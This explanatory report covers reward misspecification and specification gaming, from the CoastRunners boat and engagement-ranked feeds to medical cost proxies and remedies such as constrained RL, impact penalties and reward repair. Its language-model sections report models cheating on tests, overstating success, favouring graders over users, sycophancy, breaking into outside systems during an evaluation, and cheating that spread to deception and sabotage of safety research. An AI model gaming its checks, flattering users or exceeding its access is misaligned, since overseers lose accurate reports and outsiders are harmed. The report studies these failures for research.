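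A list of submitted cases cannot establish how often the failure happens, because people send in striking cases and leave out training runs that went as planned. Sixty failures could have come from 600 projects or from 600,000. The count also depends on judgement, because Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to separate gaming from a welcome surprise. They put the flipped brick at one end of a spectrum and AlphaGo's Move 37, which astonished Go experts and helped it win, at the other. Both count as successes for researchers who only want to know whether an algorithm can maximise a score.

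### The boat that circled

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course and earn nothing directly for getting around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a controller trained on this score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The controller found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the controller scored 20% more on average than human players.

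According to OpenAI, the controller earned more by circling than it could have by completing the course in the normal way. Its behavior was therefore correct under the written objective, and better training would only have made it circle more efficiently.

Krakovna and colleagues class the boat's circling as a result of badly designed reward shaping, since the targets were a hint about where to go. One could also call finishing an omitted attribute or an underweighted one. Suppose a normal race earns 1,000 points from targets and circling for the same time earns 1,200. Racing would then be the better policy only if the bonus for finishing exceeded 200 points. The boat would circle whether the designers omitted the bonus or set it too low, at 100 points for example. Potential-based shaping would have removed the incentive to circle, because a boat that returns to its starting point gains no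 potential, but the designers would still have needed a separate reward for finishing.

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might also have prevented the circling. That is plausible here, because anyone watching the burning boat can see that something is wrong. But raters can reward a failure they cannot see clearly, as they did with the robot hand that only seemed to hold the ball.

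### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media feeds provide more systematic evidence than a catalogue, because researchers can compare what many people see under two ranking rules. In April 2023, Twitter said its algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited the algorithm in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order.

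The table shows the difference the algorithm made compared with the chronological feed, measured in standard deviations of each answer in the chronological feed. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand.

| What users reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Tweet is partisan | not asked | +0.24 |
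| Tweet is hostile to the other side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection of tweets overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, even though it made the political part of the feed less like what users said they wanted.

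An economist might argue that people's behaviour is a better guide to their wishes than a survey. Someone who spends two minutes on an angry tweet may want it more than they admit. The audit shows that behaviour and survey answers give different objectives, but it can't establish which is the true one. It also weakens the explanation that people see angry tweets because they follow angry accounts, since the chronological feed came from the accounts they followed.

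Milli and colleagues then tried the survey answers as a target. They kept the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 that user had judged. The new feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side. Stated preference is a proxy too, and it omits any value in hearing from opponents. Many tweets were tied in this ranking, and when the researchers broke the ties in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without pushing readers further towards their own side.

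These results describe a single moment. The alternative feed also drew on only 20 tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, whereas a platform could choose from a much larger pool.

### Whether replies count for too much

Engagement is a weighted sum of several behaviours, so the fault could lie in the weights rather than in the idea of measuring engagement. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for this. In autumn 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), who each stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and independence. The researchers used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, and estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked feed.

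Posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with users' own values (−0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). In a replication, the Republican figure was slightly positive.

The likely reason is in the engagement data. People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Many replies are arguments. X has counted a predicted reply as up to 27 times as important as a predicted like. Suppose that post A has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, and that post B, which annoys people, has a 1% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply:

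- Reply worth 1 like: A scores 5.1 and B scores 1.5
- Reply worth 10 likes: A and B both score 6
- Reply worth 27 likes: A scores 7.7 and B scores 14.5

The highest weight puts the annoying post first, even though people are five times as likely to like the other one. An adaptive ranker may then make this worse. It shows a user more posts to argue with, the user replies to some of them, and the replies become new evidence that the user wants such posts.

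Epstein and colleagues say they haven't tested this loop causally. Their record of individual behaviour contains 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) are replies. They also had no access to the ranker, so they could not lower the weight on replies and see whether the mismatch disappeared. Their data are consistent with too high a weight on replies, but also with replies being the wrong measure, since people use the same reply button to express enthusiasm and fury.

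None of the ten predicted behaviours measures the effect on how people see their opponents, so this effect is more clearly an omitted attribute, whatever the weights are.

One experiment suggests that the effects can last. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users in 2023 to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and made their opinions more conservative on several subjects, including the war in Ukraine. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. This may be partly because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm shows them, so its choices still shape their chronological feed after they turn the algorithm off, a limitation that Milli and colleagues mention in their own study. Neither change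 significantly affected hostility between the parties, which fits earlier null results on Facebook and Instagram and tempers the audit's finding about how people felt straight after reading. People disagree about whether a shift in opinion is harmful, but a measure of engagement would not detect it.

A better target need not hurt the platform much. Northwestern University (2026) reports a trial of a feed that moved very frequent posters down, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely. The researchers compared it with an engagement-based feed and a chronological one, analysing about 20 million posts over two months. The redesigned feed cut exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. In an earlier study that Milli and colleagues cite, moving hostile posts down on Twitter did not reduce likes or shares. In the stylised recommender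 model, by contrast, every late gain in engagement made users worse off. Real feeds may still have room to improve both engagement and users' welfare.

### Medical cost in place of medical need

Hospitals in the United States use software to find patients who would benefit from extra help, such as more nursing time and easier access to appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large hospital. The software predicted what each patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra help.

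The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker, on average, than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing patients so that the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off would raise the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

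They then changed only the target. When they trained a predictor on total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. Training it on the number of active chronic conditions instead raised that to 26.7%. Working with the manufacturer, they also tested a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84%.

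The wrong measure caused this failure. The evidence is unusually direct, because the researchers changed only the target and the outcome changed. The new target is still a proxy, because a condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it. Patients who seldom see a doctor may therefore look healthier than they are.

Regulators in New York wrote to the software's owner, UnitedHealth, soon after the study appeared. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule requiring health-care providers to look for decision tools that use inputs such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Checking the inputs for race would not have caught this fault, because the software did not use race.

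A second medical case looks similar but has a different cause. Zech and colleagues (2018) studied a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts this as reward hacking. But the target was pneumonia itself, which is what the doctors wanted to know, so a more accurate objective would not have helped. The training data did not separate the disease from the hospital, just as the CoinRun levels did not separate the coin from the end of the level. Scans that broke this link might have helped.

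### An added reward in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon found that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in May.

OpenAI had trained the model on several reward signals. For this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the new signal favoured flattery. OpenAI judged that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

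A signal can lose influence without changing at all. Suppose that the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total is a weighted average of the two:

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The order reverses once the ratings have more than a third of the weight. The main signal still scores the frank answer higher by the same margin, but the ratings now outweigh that margin.

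On this account, the fault lay in how the thumbs-up signal was weighted. But a thumbs-up is also a poor measure of answer quality, so the measure itself could equally be at fault. OpenAI's evidence does not distinguish between these explanations. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and the company gave only an early assessment of how they had interacted. It published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

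Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. A trial that counts users' approval is bound to favour a model whose training has pushed it towards winning approval. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release specifically checked for flattery, and OpenAI went ahead.

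A year later, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Rogero summarises OpenAI's explanation. The company had built a reward to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers with such creatures higher than similar answers without them. Models trained on this reward learned to mention goblins, and OpenAI reinforced the tendency by training further models on their answers. In this case the measure was at fault, because it counted mentions of goblins as a sign of personality. Changing the reward's weight might have made them rarer, but the reward would still have favoured them.

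### Rewards made of tests and rubrics

Developers now train many language models on automated checks that leave a good deal unmeasured. For programming, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run small parts of a program and compare the results with the right answers. For essays or advice, it may be a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model uses to grade each answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on one kind of rubric can weaken abilities the rubric doesn't cover, which they called a seesaw effect. Training only on rubrics for following instructions made the model's writing less creative, and training only on rubrics for creativity and empathy made it worse at following strict instructions. The model also learned early on to begin by complimenting the user's question or to end by praising its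 own answer. Both habits earned higher scores from the grader, so the researchers had to add a criterion against them.

Unscored qualities can get worse as scored ones improve, but this does not prove that they compete for a shared budget. A model can also lose a skill because training stops exercising it, and in that case a modest amount of practice would restore the skill without making the scored ones worse. The compliments are easier to diagnose as the result of a wrong measure, because the grader counted praise as quality.

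Unit tests usually fall short as a target because they cover too little. In an experiment by Beigi and colleagues, models learned to write code that passed an incomplete test suite but failed the complete one. Learning to cheat can also change a model's behaviour outside programming. Rogero reports that a model Anthropic studied became far more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research after it learned to cheat on such tasks, although the tests scored neither behaviour. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from ordinary chats but not from more complex tasks.

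Unlike Krakovna's catalogue, some of this work gives rates. They vary enormously:

- METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark.
- Cursor had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard programming benchmark. It judged that in 63% of the successful ones, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.
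- Transluce examined real coding sessions and found that nearly 2% contained severe cases of overstating success or weakening the checks on the work.

The last figure counts only flagrant or highly consequential behaviour, so it isn't comparable with the others. Task difficulty also affects the rate. Rogero cites a benchmark on which models that were honest on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. A single rate of reward hacking for language models would therefore mean very little.

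Explicit instructions did not make up for what the tests left out when METR tried them on a model in 2025. The model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original wording, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer would have intended. All the published rates are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 attempts for each wording, so the rise to 95% may well be chance.

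In one study, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the model o3 different beliefs about what its users, its developers and its grader preferred, and tested what it did when these preferences conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training went on, as one would expect if training rewarded only the grader's score.

These failures can affect people outside the test. In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skill, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Rogero describes the attack as an apparent attempt to cheat on the evaluation. METR investigated it in August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be finding out how the scorer worked. One possible cause is that the evaluation's score ignored harm to outsiders. Another is that OpenAI, according to Rogero, had kept training the models while they were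 successfully exploiting one of its internal systems, which would have reinforced the habit. The public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

### Scores that depend on how one counts cheating

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same set-up. Depending on how METR scored the cheating, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

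The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if those three attempts are dropped, and 70% if they count as successes. The first method therefore puts the time horizon below this length, and the other two put it above.

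None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, but it may have cheated only because that was quicker. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out would be fair if cheating were equally likely on every task, but models may cheat more on the tasks they find hardest, and the remaining attempts would then overstate their ability. METR did not regard any of the results as a robust measure of what Sol could do.

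In this case the tests were a proxy for the model's ability, and the measure was again at fault, since a pass did not always mean that the model could do the work. This problem affects decisions as well as research. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours (an invented threshold), Sol would have needed them under one way of counting but not under another.

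## Limits on the controller and revision of its objective

Developers mostly dealt with the failures in language models one at a time, after somebody had noticed them. A designer can also limit a controller before it runs, by capping a quantity or penalising changes to the world in general, or plan from the start to keep revising the objective. These remedies require designers to know very different things in advance.

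### A cap instead of a price

Suppose the office's occupants will accept two hours of stale air in a ten-hour day. A fixed penalty for each stale hour cannot produce that result, because any penalty below the break-even point of 4 units leads to ten stale hours and any penalty above it leads to none.

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state the limit itself. At each step the environment returns a cost alongside the reward, and the cost counts only what the designer wants to limit, here 1 for each stale hour. The problem, called a constrained Markov decision process, is to

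maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_C is the expected total cost of a run and d is the limit, here 2. The usual approach uses the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ is a price that can never be negative. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − d)).

The penalty weight rises while the controller exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) points out that a fixed penalty is the special case of this update where the step size η is zero.

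In the office example, suppose η is 0.12 and the controller adapts fully each day. The penalty starts at 0, so the controller keeps the supply closed and the day exceeds the limit by eight stale hours. The penalty rises by 0.96 a day until it reaches 4.80 on the sixth day, when the controller opens the supply. Each day with the supply open is two stale hours under the limit, which lowers the penalty by 0.24. After four such days the penalty is 3.84, the controller closes the supply for a day, and the cycle repeats.

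This averages exactly two stale hours a day, so the controller meets the constraint. The people in the building still get a whole day of stale air every week, because the constraint limits only the average. If they wanted no more than two stale hours on any one day, a timer that opens the supply after two stale hours would do better, with the same average score of −112 a day. Ramirez and colleagues likewise recommend enforcing a requirement directly where the structure of the problem allows it, and using multipliers where it does not.

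A learned multiplier is still only a weight at any given moment, so it cannot make the half-open setting C, which scores 4 for energy and 4 for air, beat both extremes. Ramirez and colleagues study a similar problem, minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5 the answer is x = 0.52, but every fixed penalty leads to one end of the range. Plain multiplier updates do not settle on the answer either. When the researchers added damping, which makes the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated one, the method found the right answer at every limit they tested.

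Penalizing only the shortfall also works in the office. If the designer requires an air score of at least 4 and deducts 2 units for each point below that, A scores 10 − 8 = 2, B scores 0 and C scores 4. Ramirez and colleagues criticize penalties on the whole quantity but exempt penalties of this kind.

### Evidence on learned multipliers

In their main comparison, Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a learned multiplier, 15 of the runs hit the target. Accuracy was 84% at the target, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty. They concede that a finer search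 might well have found a suitable penalty, but each attempt requires a full training run. In another example, finding a penalty that made a network half empty took seven runs, whereas a constrained method could do it in one. The multiplier lengthened a run by about 5% in one setting and by under 2% in another.

A penalty multiplier that suits one task may also be useless on the next. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers in five simulated environments and recorded the largest that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level. It was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. In a simulated power plant, *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) found that a learned multiplier gave the fewest violations. Fixed multipliers did noticeably better when they were close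 to the learned values. Much of the benefit of learning the multiplier therefore came from finding the right value.

Lagrangian methods are harder to use in reinforcement learning than in classification, because the controller's behaviour changes while the multiplier is adjusting to it. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that results were sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, with oscillations large enough to disturb training. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) addresses this problem by adjusting the multiplier with a standard feedback controller from control engineering. On the benchmark *GUARD* (2023), Lagrangian methods were generally the best at limiting safety violations, but with robot arms they struggled to learn the task at all.

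Another argument for limits over penalties is accountability. An inspector can check whether a controller stays within a limit of two stale hours, and raising that limit to four is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty from 5 to 3 may have a larger effect, yet be mistaken for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues consider this the most fundamental objection to fixed penalties, though they would keep penalties for preferences that have no natural threshold. A constraint met in training can also fail on new data. For example, a controller trained without data from crowded lecture halls may exceed its limit in one.

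### A robot that covers dirt with rugs

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tests a penalty in a setting small enough to check by counting. A robot operates in a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. On each of 40 steps, it can move, vacuum, or cover the dirt beneath it with a rug. It can carry one unit of dirt at a time. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, including those where a rug covers the dirt. The true reward is 1 for each unit that reaches the bin.

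Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt reached a sensor reading of 24.0 and delivered nothing, while the one that always delivered reached 23.9 and put an average of 3.6 units in the bin.

The penalty charges for a cost of 1 whenever the robot covers dirt, and another 1 if the run ends while it is still carrying some. If the proxy total is the rise in the sensor reading over a run, every unit of dirt fits one of these rows:

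| What happens to the dirt | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot picks it up but never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the rows gives an exact identity for any policy:

proxy total = true total + cost total.

A controller trained on the sensor alone covered two units and delivered none. With the penalty, the controller delivered two units, covered none, and still held a third unit when the run ended. The true reward rose from 0 to 2 out of a possible 4.

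The multiplier was fixed at 2, so this experiment tested a price and not a cap. Substituting the identity into the penalised reward gives

proxy − λ × cost = true + (1 − λ) × cost.

With λ = 1 and no discounting, the penalised reward equals the true reward. Osei correctly stresses that the robot never received the true reward in training, but the designer knew enough to write it in another form. The cost term penalises two loopholes that Osei already knew about. If the robot could also sweep dirt behind the bin, where the sensor cannot register it, the reading would rise without a penalty and the penalised reward would no longer equal the true reward.

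Osei proposes a stronger method based on the identity but did not test it. If the environment prevents the total cost of a run from exceeding K, the true total is at least the proxy total minus K in every run. With K = 1, a rise of 4 in the reading would guarantee at least three deliveries. The bound would also hold for a robot that did nothing all day, so it does not by itself ensure any deliveries.

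The experiment is slight. It comes from a single-author preprint, used one layout, and has one reported final run for each controller. The penalised controller trained for 800 episodes and the unpenalised one for 500. Half of each of the penalised controller's training batches came from demonstrations of honest delivery, while the paper describes none for the unpenalised controller. In an earlier version, the demonstrations were lost partway through training and the true reward fell back towards the unpenalised level, so the demonstrations probably account for a good part of the improvement. The reporting also has slips, such as the claim that the penalised controller abandoned no dirt, when the paper's own totals show one unit.

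### Holding everything else still

A cap protects only what somebody has named. The alternative is to discourage change in whatever the task does not require. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what this would achieve if a controller could do it perfectly. In their model of attributes that share a budget, suppose the controller leaves every omitted attribute exactly where it started. Let the proxy be the true utility function with those starting values filled in:

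proxy(scored attributes) = U(scored attributes, omitted attributes at their starting values).

Under Proposition 2, the proxy then equals the true utility in every state the controller can reach, so any increase in the proxy benefits people.

If the recommender has to keep diversity and well-being at 6, revenue and engagement can each grow only to 3.74, where they use up the spare budget. The controller stops there, with true utility at 19.5 instead of falling to 14.1. The restriction also rules out the best state, which has a utility of 20, because reaching it means letting diversity and well-being drop to 5. This half-unit loss is small compared with the collapse the restriction prevents, although in other problems the forbidden trades could be worth much more.

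A designer who could list every omitted attribute in order to freeze it could equally have put it in the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that restraining a controller's effect on a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. Practical methods therefore penalise a general measure of change. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most of them in one form:

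R(s) = R_specified(s) − λ × d(s, b).

Here b is a baseline (the state the world would be in under some safe default), d measures how far the actual state s is from b, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

### Measuring a change

Relative reachability measures how many states the controller has put out of reach. If ten states are reachable in the baseline and only six of them are still reachable after a robot breaks a vase, the penalty is 4/10, or 0.4. The robot receives no penalty for pushing a box that it can push back. The measure penalizes irreversible changes most heavily, so the objective doesn't need a specific rule about vases.

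Counting states treats them all as equally important. Attainable utility preservation instead measures how much the controller's ability to achieve each of a set of other goals has changed. Suppose its ability to achieve three such goals was scored 5, 8 and 2 in the baseline and is now scored 5, 3 and 4. The average absolute change is (0 + 5 + 2) ÷ 3 = 2.33, and the gain on the third goal adds to the penalty just as a loss would. Someone also has to choose the goals. Lindner and colleagues argue that all current measures need some such notion of value, because a change in the world can be bad, neutral or good.

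An obvious baseline is the world as it would be if the controller had done nothing from the start, but using it can lead the controller to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. Lindner and colleagues recall a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. In the baseline the vase breaks, so after collecting its reward the robot puts the vase back on the belt.

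A stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset by comparing each action with what would happen if the controller did nothing from the previous moment on. But some offsetting is useful. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks something over, and under a stepwise baseline it may gain nothing by doing so.

Another weakness is that a stepwise baseline, which looks only at the next moment, can penalize a lasting change only once. In the office, suppose that a change in the air supply counts as 1 and λ is 10. If the baseline is a supply that has stayed open since morning, each hour with it closed adds a penalty of 10 and saves 4, so the controller leaves it open. Under a stepwise baseline, the controller gets the penalty of 10 only when it closes the supply, because doing nothing after that also leaves it closed, and it saves 40 over the day.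 A measure that adds up the later effects of each action could fix this, but somebody would have to predict those effects.

Doing nothing may not be safe. A car whose controller does nothing on a motorway will probably crash, and pipes may burst in an unheated office during a hard frost. Lindner and colleagues consider finding a safe baseline for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use these penalties there. That rules out the penalties for most of the adaptive controllers in this report's examples, at least for now.

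A penalty on changes to the world can work less well when the controller is better at prediction. If small disturbances can have large effects, almost any action eventually changes a great deal, and a controller that predicts well will account for more of those changes. A high penalty weight λ then discourages it from acting at all. If the designer lowers λ until the controller acts, the penalty may no longer prevent the changes that matter.

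Test results are encouraging but narrow. In 2018, Krakovna and others compared several versions in small gridworlds, and later work extended attainable utility preservation to more complex environments. Lindner and colleagues call the initial results promising for some types of side effect. Those tests provide little evidence of how the methods would perform in a building or a social network, where no one can list all the reachable states.

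### A stop button alone guarantees nothing

Objectives seldom stay fixed in practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model by letting people observe the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it, or switch the controller off.

This does not help in the worst case. Suppose the controller raises revenue by 0.01 an hour while destroying 100 units of diversity an hour. The model allows this because revenue, the proxy, still rises. A sufficiently wasteful controller will do net harm before the next review, however soon that review comes. Proposition 3 states that the best guaranteed gain is zero, which people get by never starting the controller.

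Such a controller destroys diversity for almost no gain, whereas the harmful recommender increased revenue by doing so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that optimisation is efficient. A state is efficiently reachable if no other feasible state does at least as well on the proxy while changing at least one attribute less and none more. Under this definition, the controller can still reduce omitted attributes, but only to free resources for scored ones.

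Under Theorem 3, the designer should score the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities, meaning those where a unit of budget adds the most utility, and treat the rest as constant. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, every efficient improvement on this proxy then also benefits people.

The recommender shows why. When revenue and engagement are at 3.74 and the other two attributes are at 6, the sensitivities are 0.134 for the first pair and 0.083 for the second. Moving a small amount of budget from diversity to revenue therefore gains people about 0.134 per unit moved and loses them about 0.083. The sensitivities change during the move, but the resulting error grows with the square of the distance while the gain grows in proportion to it, so the gain is larger if the move is short enough. The guarantee no longer holds at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities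 are equal and no group of attributes deserves priority.

### How fast people must respond

Proposition 4 combines these short moves into a sequence. If the controller changes the world at a speed below ε and people can revise its proxy every δ units of time, the world changes by less than ε × δ between revisions. As long as that change stays within the neighbourhood of Theorem 3, people gain in every interval.

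Suppose the recommender raises revenue and engagement by 0.5 a day each, starting from 3.74, and lowers diversity and well-being to stay within the budget. True utility starts at 19.5 and reaches 19.98 after three days, just past its peak of 20. It then falls to 19.1 after five days and 14.1 by the end of the week. A team that checks daily will find on the third day that true utility has become more sensitive to diversity and well-being than to revenue and engagement, and can change the proxy with almost no loss. With weekly checks, the team would not discover this until utility had already fallen to 14.1. If the controller worked seven times as fast, daily checks would be just as late.

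Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is that the controller must not change the world too quickly relative to the time people take to react. The guarantee depends on the product of speed and delay, so an engineer who doubles the speed of adaptation has to halve the time between reviews to keep it. If Cursor updated its code-suggestion model every two hours, as fast as it can collect the data, a weekly review would come after more than 80 updates. Slowing the controller down also satisfies the condition, and is sometimes the only option, because a committee or a regulator can't meet every two hours.

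People must also remain able to intervene. The guarantee would fail if the controller made its proxy harder to change, or if a company came to depend on the revenue and refused to switch the controller off.

Proposition 5 combines revision with holding some attributes fixed. In each round, people score only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the controller leaves the others unchanged. Starting from (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), they could score revenue and diversity first, which would settle at 5 each while engagement and well-being stayed fixed. Scoring engagement and well-being next brings them to 5 as well, and true utility reaches its maximum of 20. This result assumes that utility is concave and the constraint convex, which roughly means that extremes are never better than a balance. It also requires a controller that is efficient and can leave chosen attributes unchanged, and Zhuang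 and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each of these properties is hard to build.

People have the harder task because, to pick the most sensitive attributes, they must know how much every attribute matters now, including those the controller is not scoring. A team that has never thought about well-being will not notice when it starts to matter more. The model covers only one person with settled preferences, and uncertainty, human error and disagreement are left to future work.

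### Repairing a reward from comparisons

People may be able to correct a reward without naming what is wrong with it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed a method for this in 2025, which they call preference-based reward repair. It keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction g:

repaired reward = written reward + g.

The method needs a reference policy, such as an old controller or one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Each round has three steps:

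1. Train a controller on the current reward.
2. Collect runs from the new controller and the reference policy, and ask which of each pair is better.
3. Fit g to all the answers so far, then start again.

Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the third step adds two terms to choose among them. Where the written reward already ranked a pair correctly, g should stay near zero on both runs. Where it ranked them wrongly, g should lower the reward of the worse run instead of raising that of the better one. In the tomato gridworld, where the reference policy waters only some of the tomatoes, the correction without these terms gave high rewards for whatever the reference policy did, so the controller learned to copy it and ignored the other tomatoes.

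Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested repair on the pandemic, glucose, traffic and tomato simulators. They compared it with learning a reward from scratch, other ways of fitting a correction, and the earlier method of penalising departures from the reference policy. After two rounds, repair had the highest true reward in every simulator except traffic, where it tied with learning from scratch. They later repeated the main comparison with nine random seeds. Outside traffic, repair did better than each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round, and no alternative did significantly better than repair in any simulator once feedback had begun.

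| Simulator | Runs from each policy | Comparisons per round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato gridworld | 19 | 361 | 722 |
| Traffic | 19 | 361 | 722 |
| Glucose | 39 | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Pandemic | 79 | 6,241 | 12,482 |

If each comparison took a minute, a figure assumed here for illustration, two rounds would take 12 hours for traffic and about 208 hours for the pandemic. The pandemic comparisons would also be hard to judge quickly, because each run covers 192 steps of policy and people would have to weigh infections against months of restrictions. The 6,241 comparisons in each pandemic round involve only 158 different runs, so ranking the runs might take far less work than judging every pair, but the study did not try that.

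The answers to these questions all came from the true reward, with some random error, rather than from people, because expert labelling would have been too expensive. In the tomato gridworld, slightly noisier answers did not lower performance, but doubling the noise setting did. For example, doubling it reduces the chance of labelling a pair correctly from 90% to 75%.

The quality of the reference policy mattered surprisingly little, and even a randomly initialised one gave similar results. The method was more sensitive to the quality of the written reward. It did not reach near-optimal performance when it started from a random reward in the tomato gridworld, which fits its assumption that the designer got most things right.

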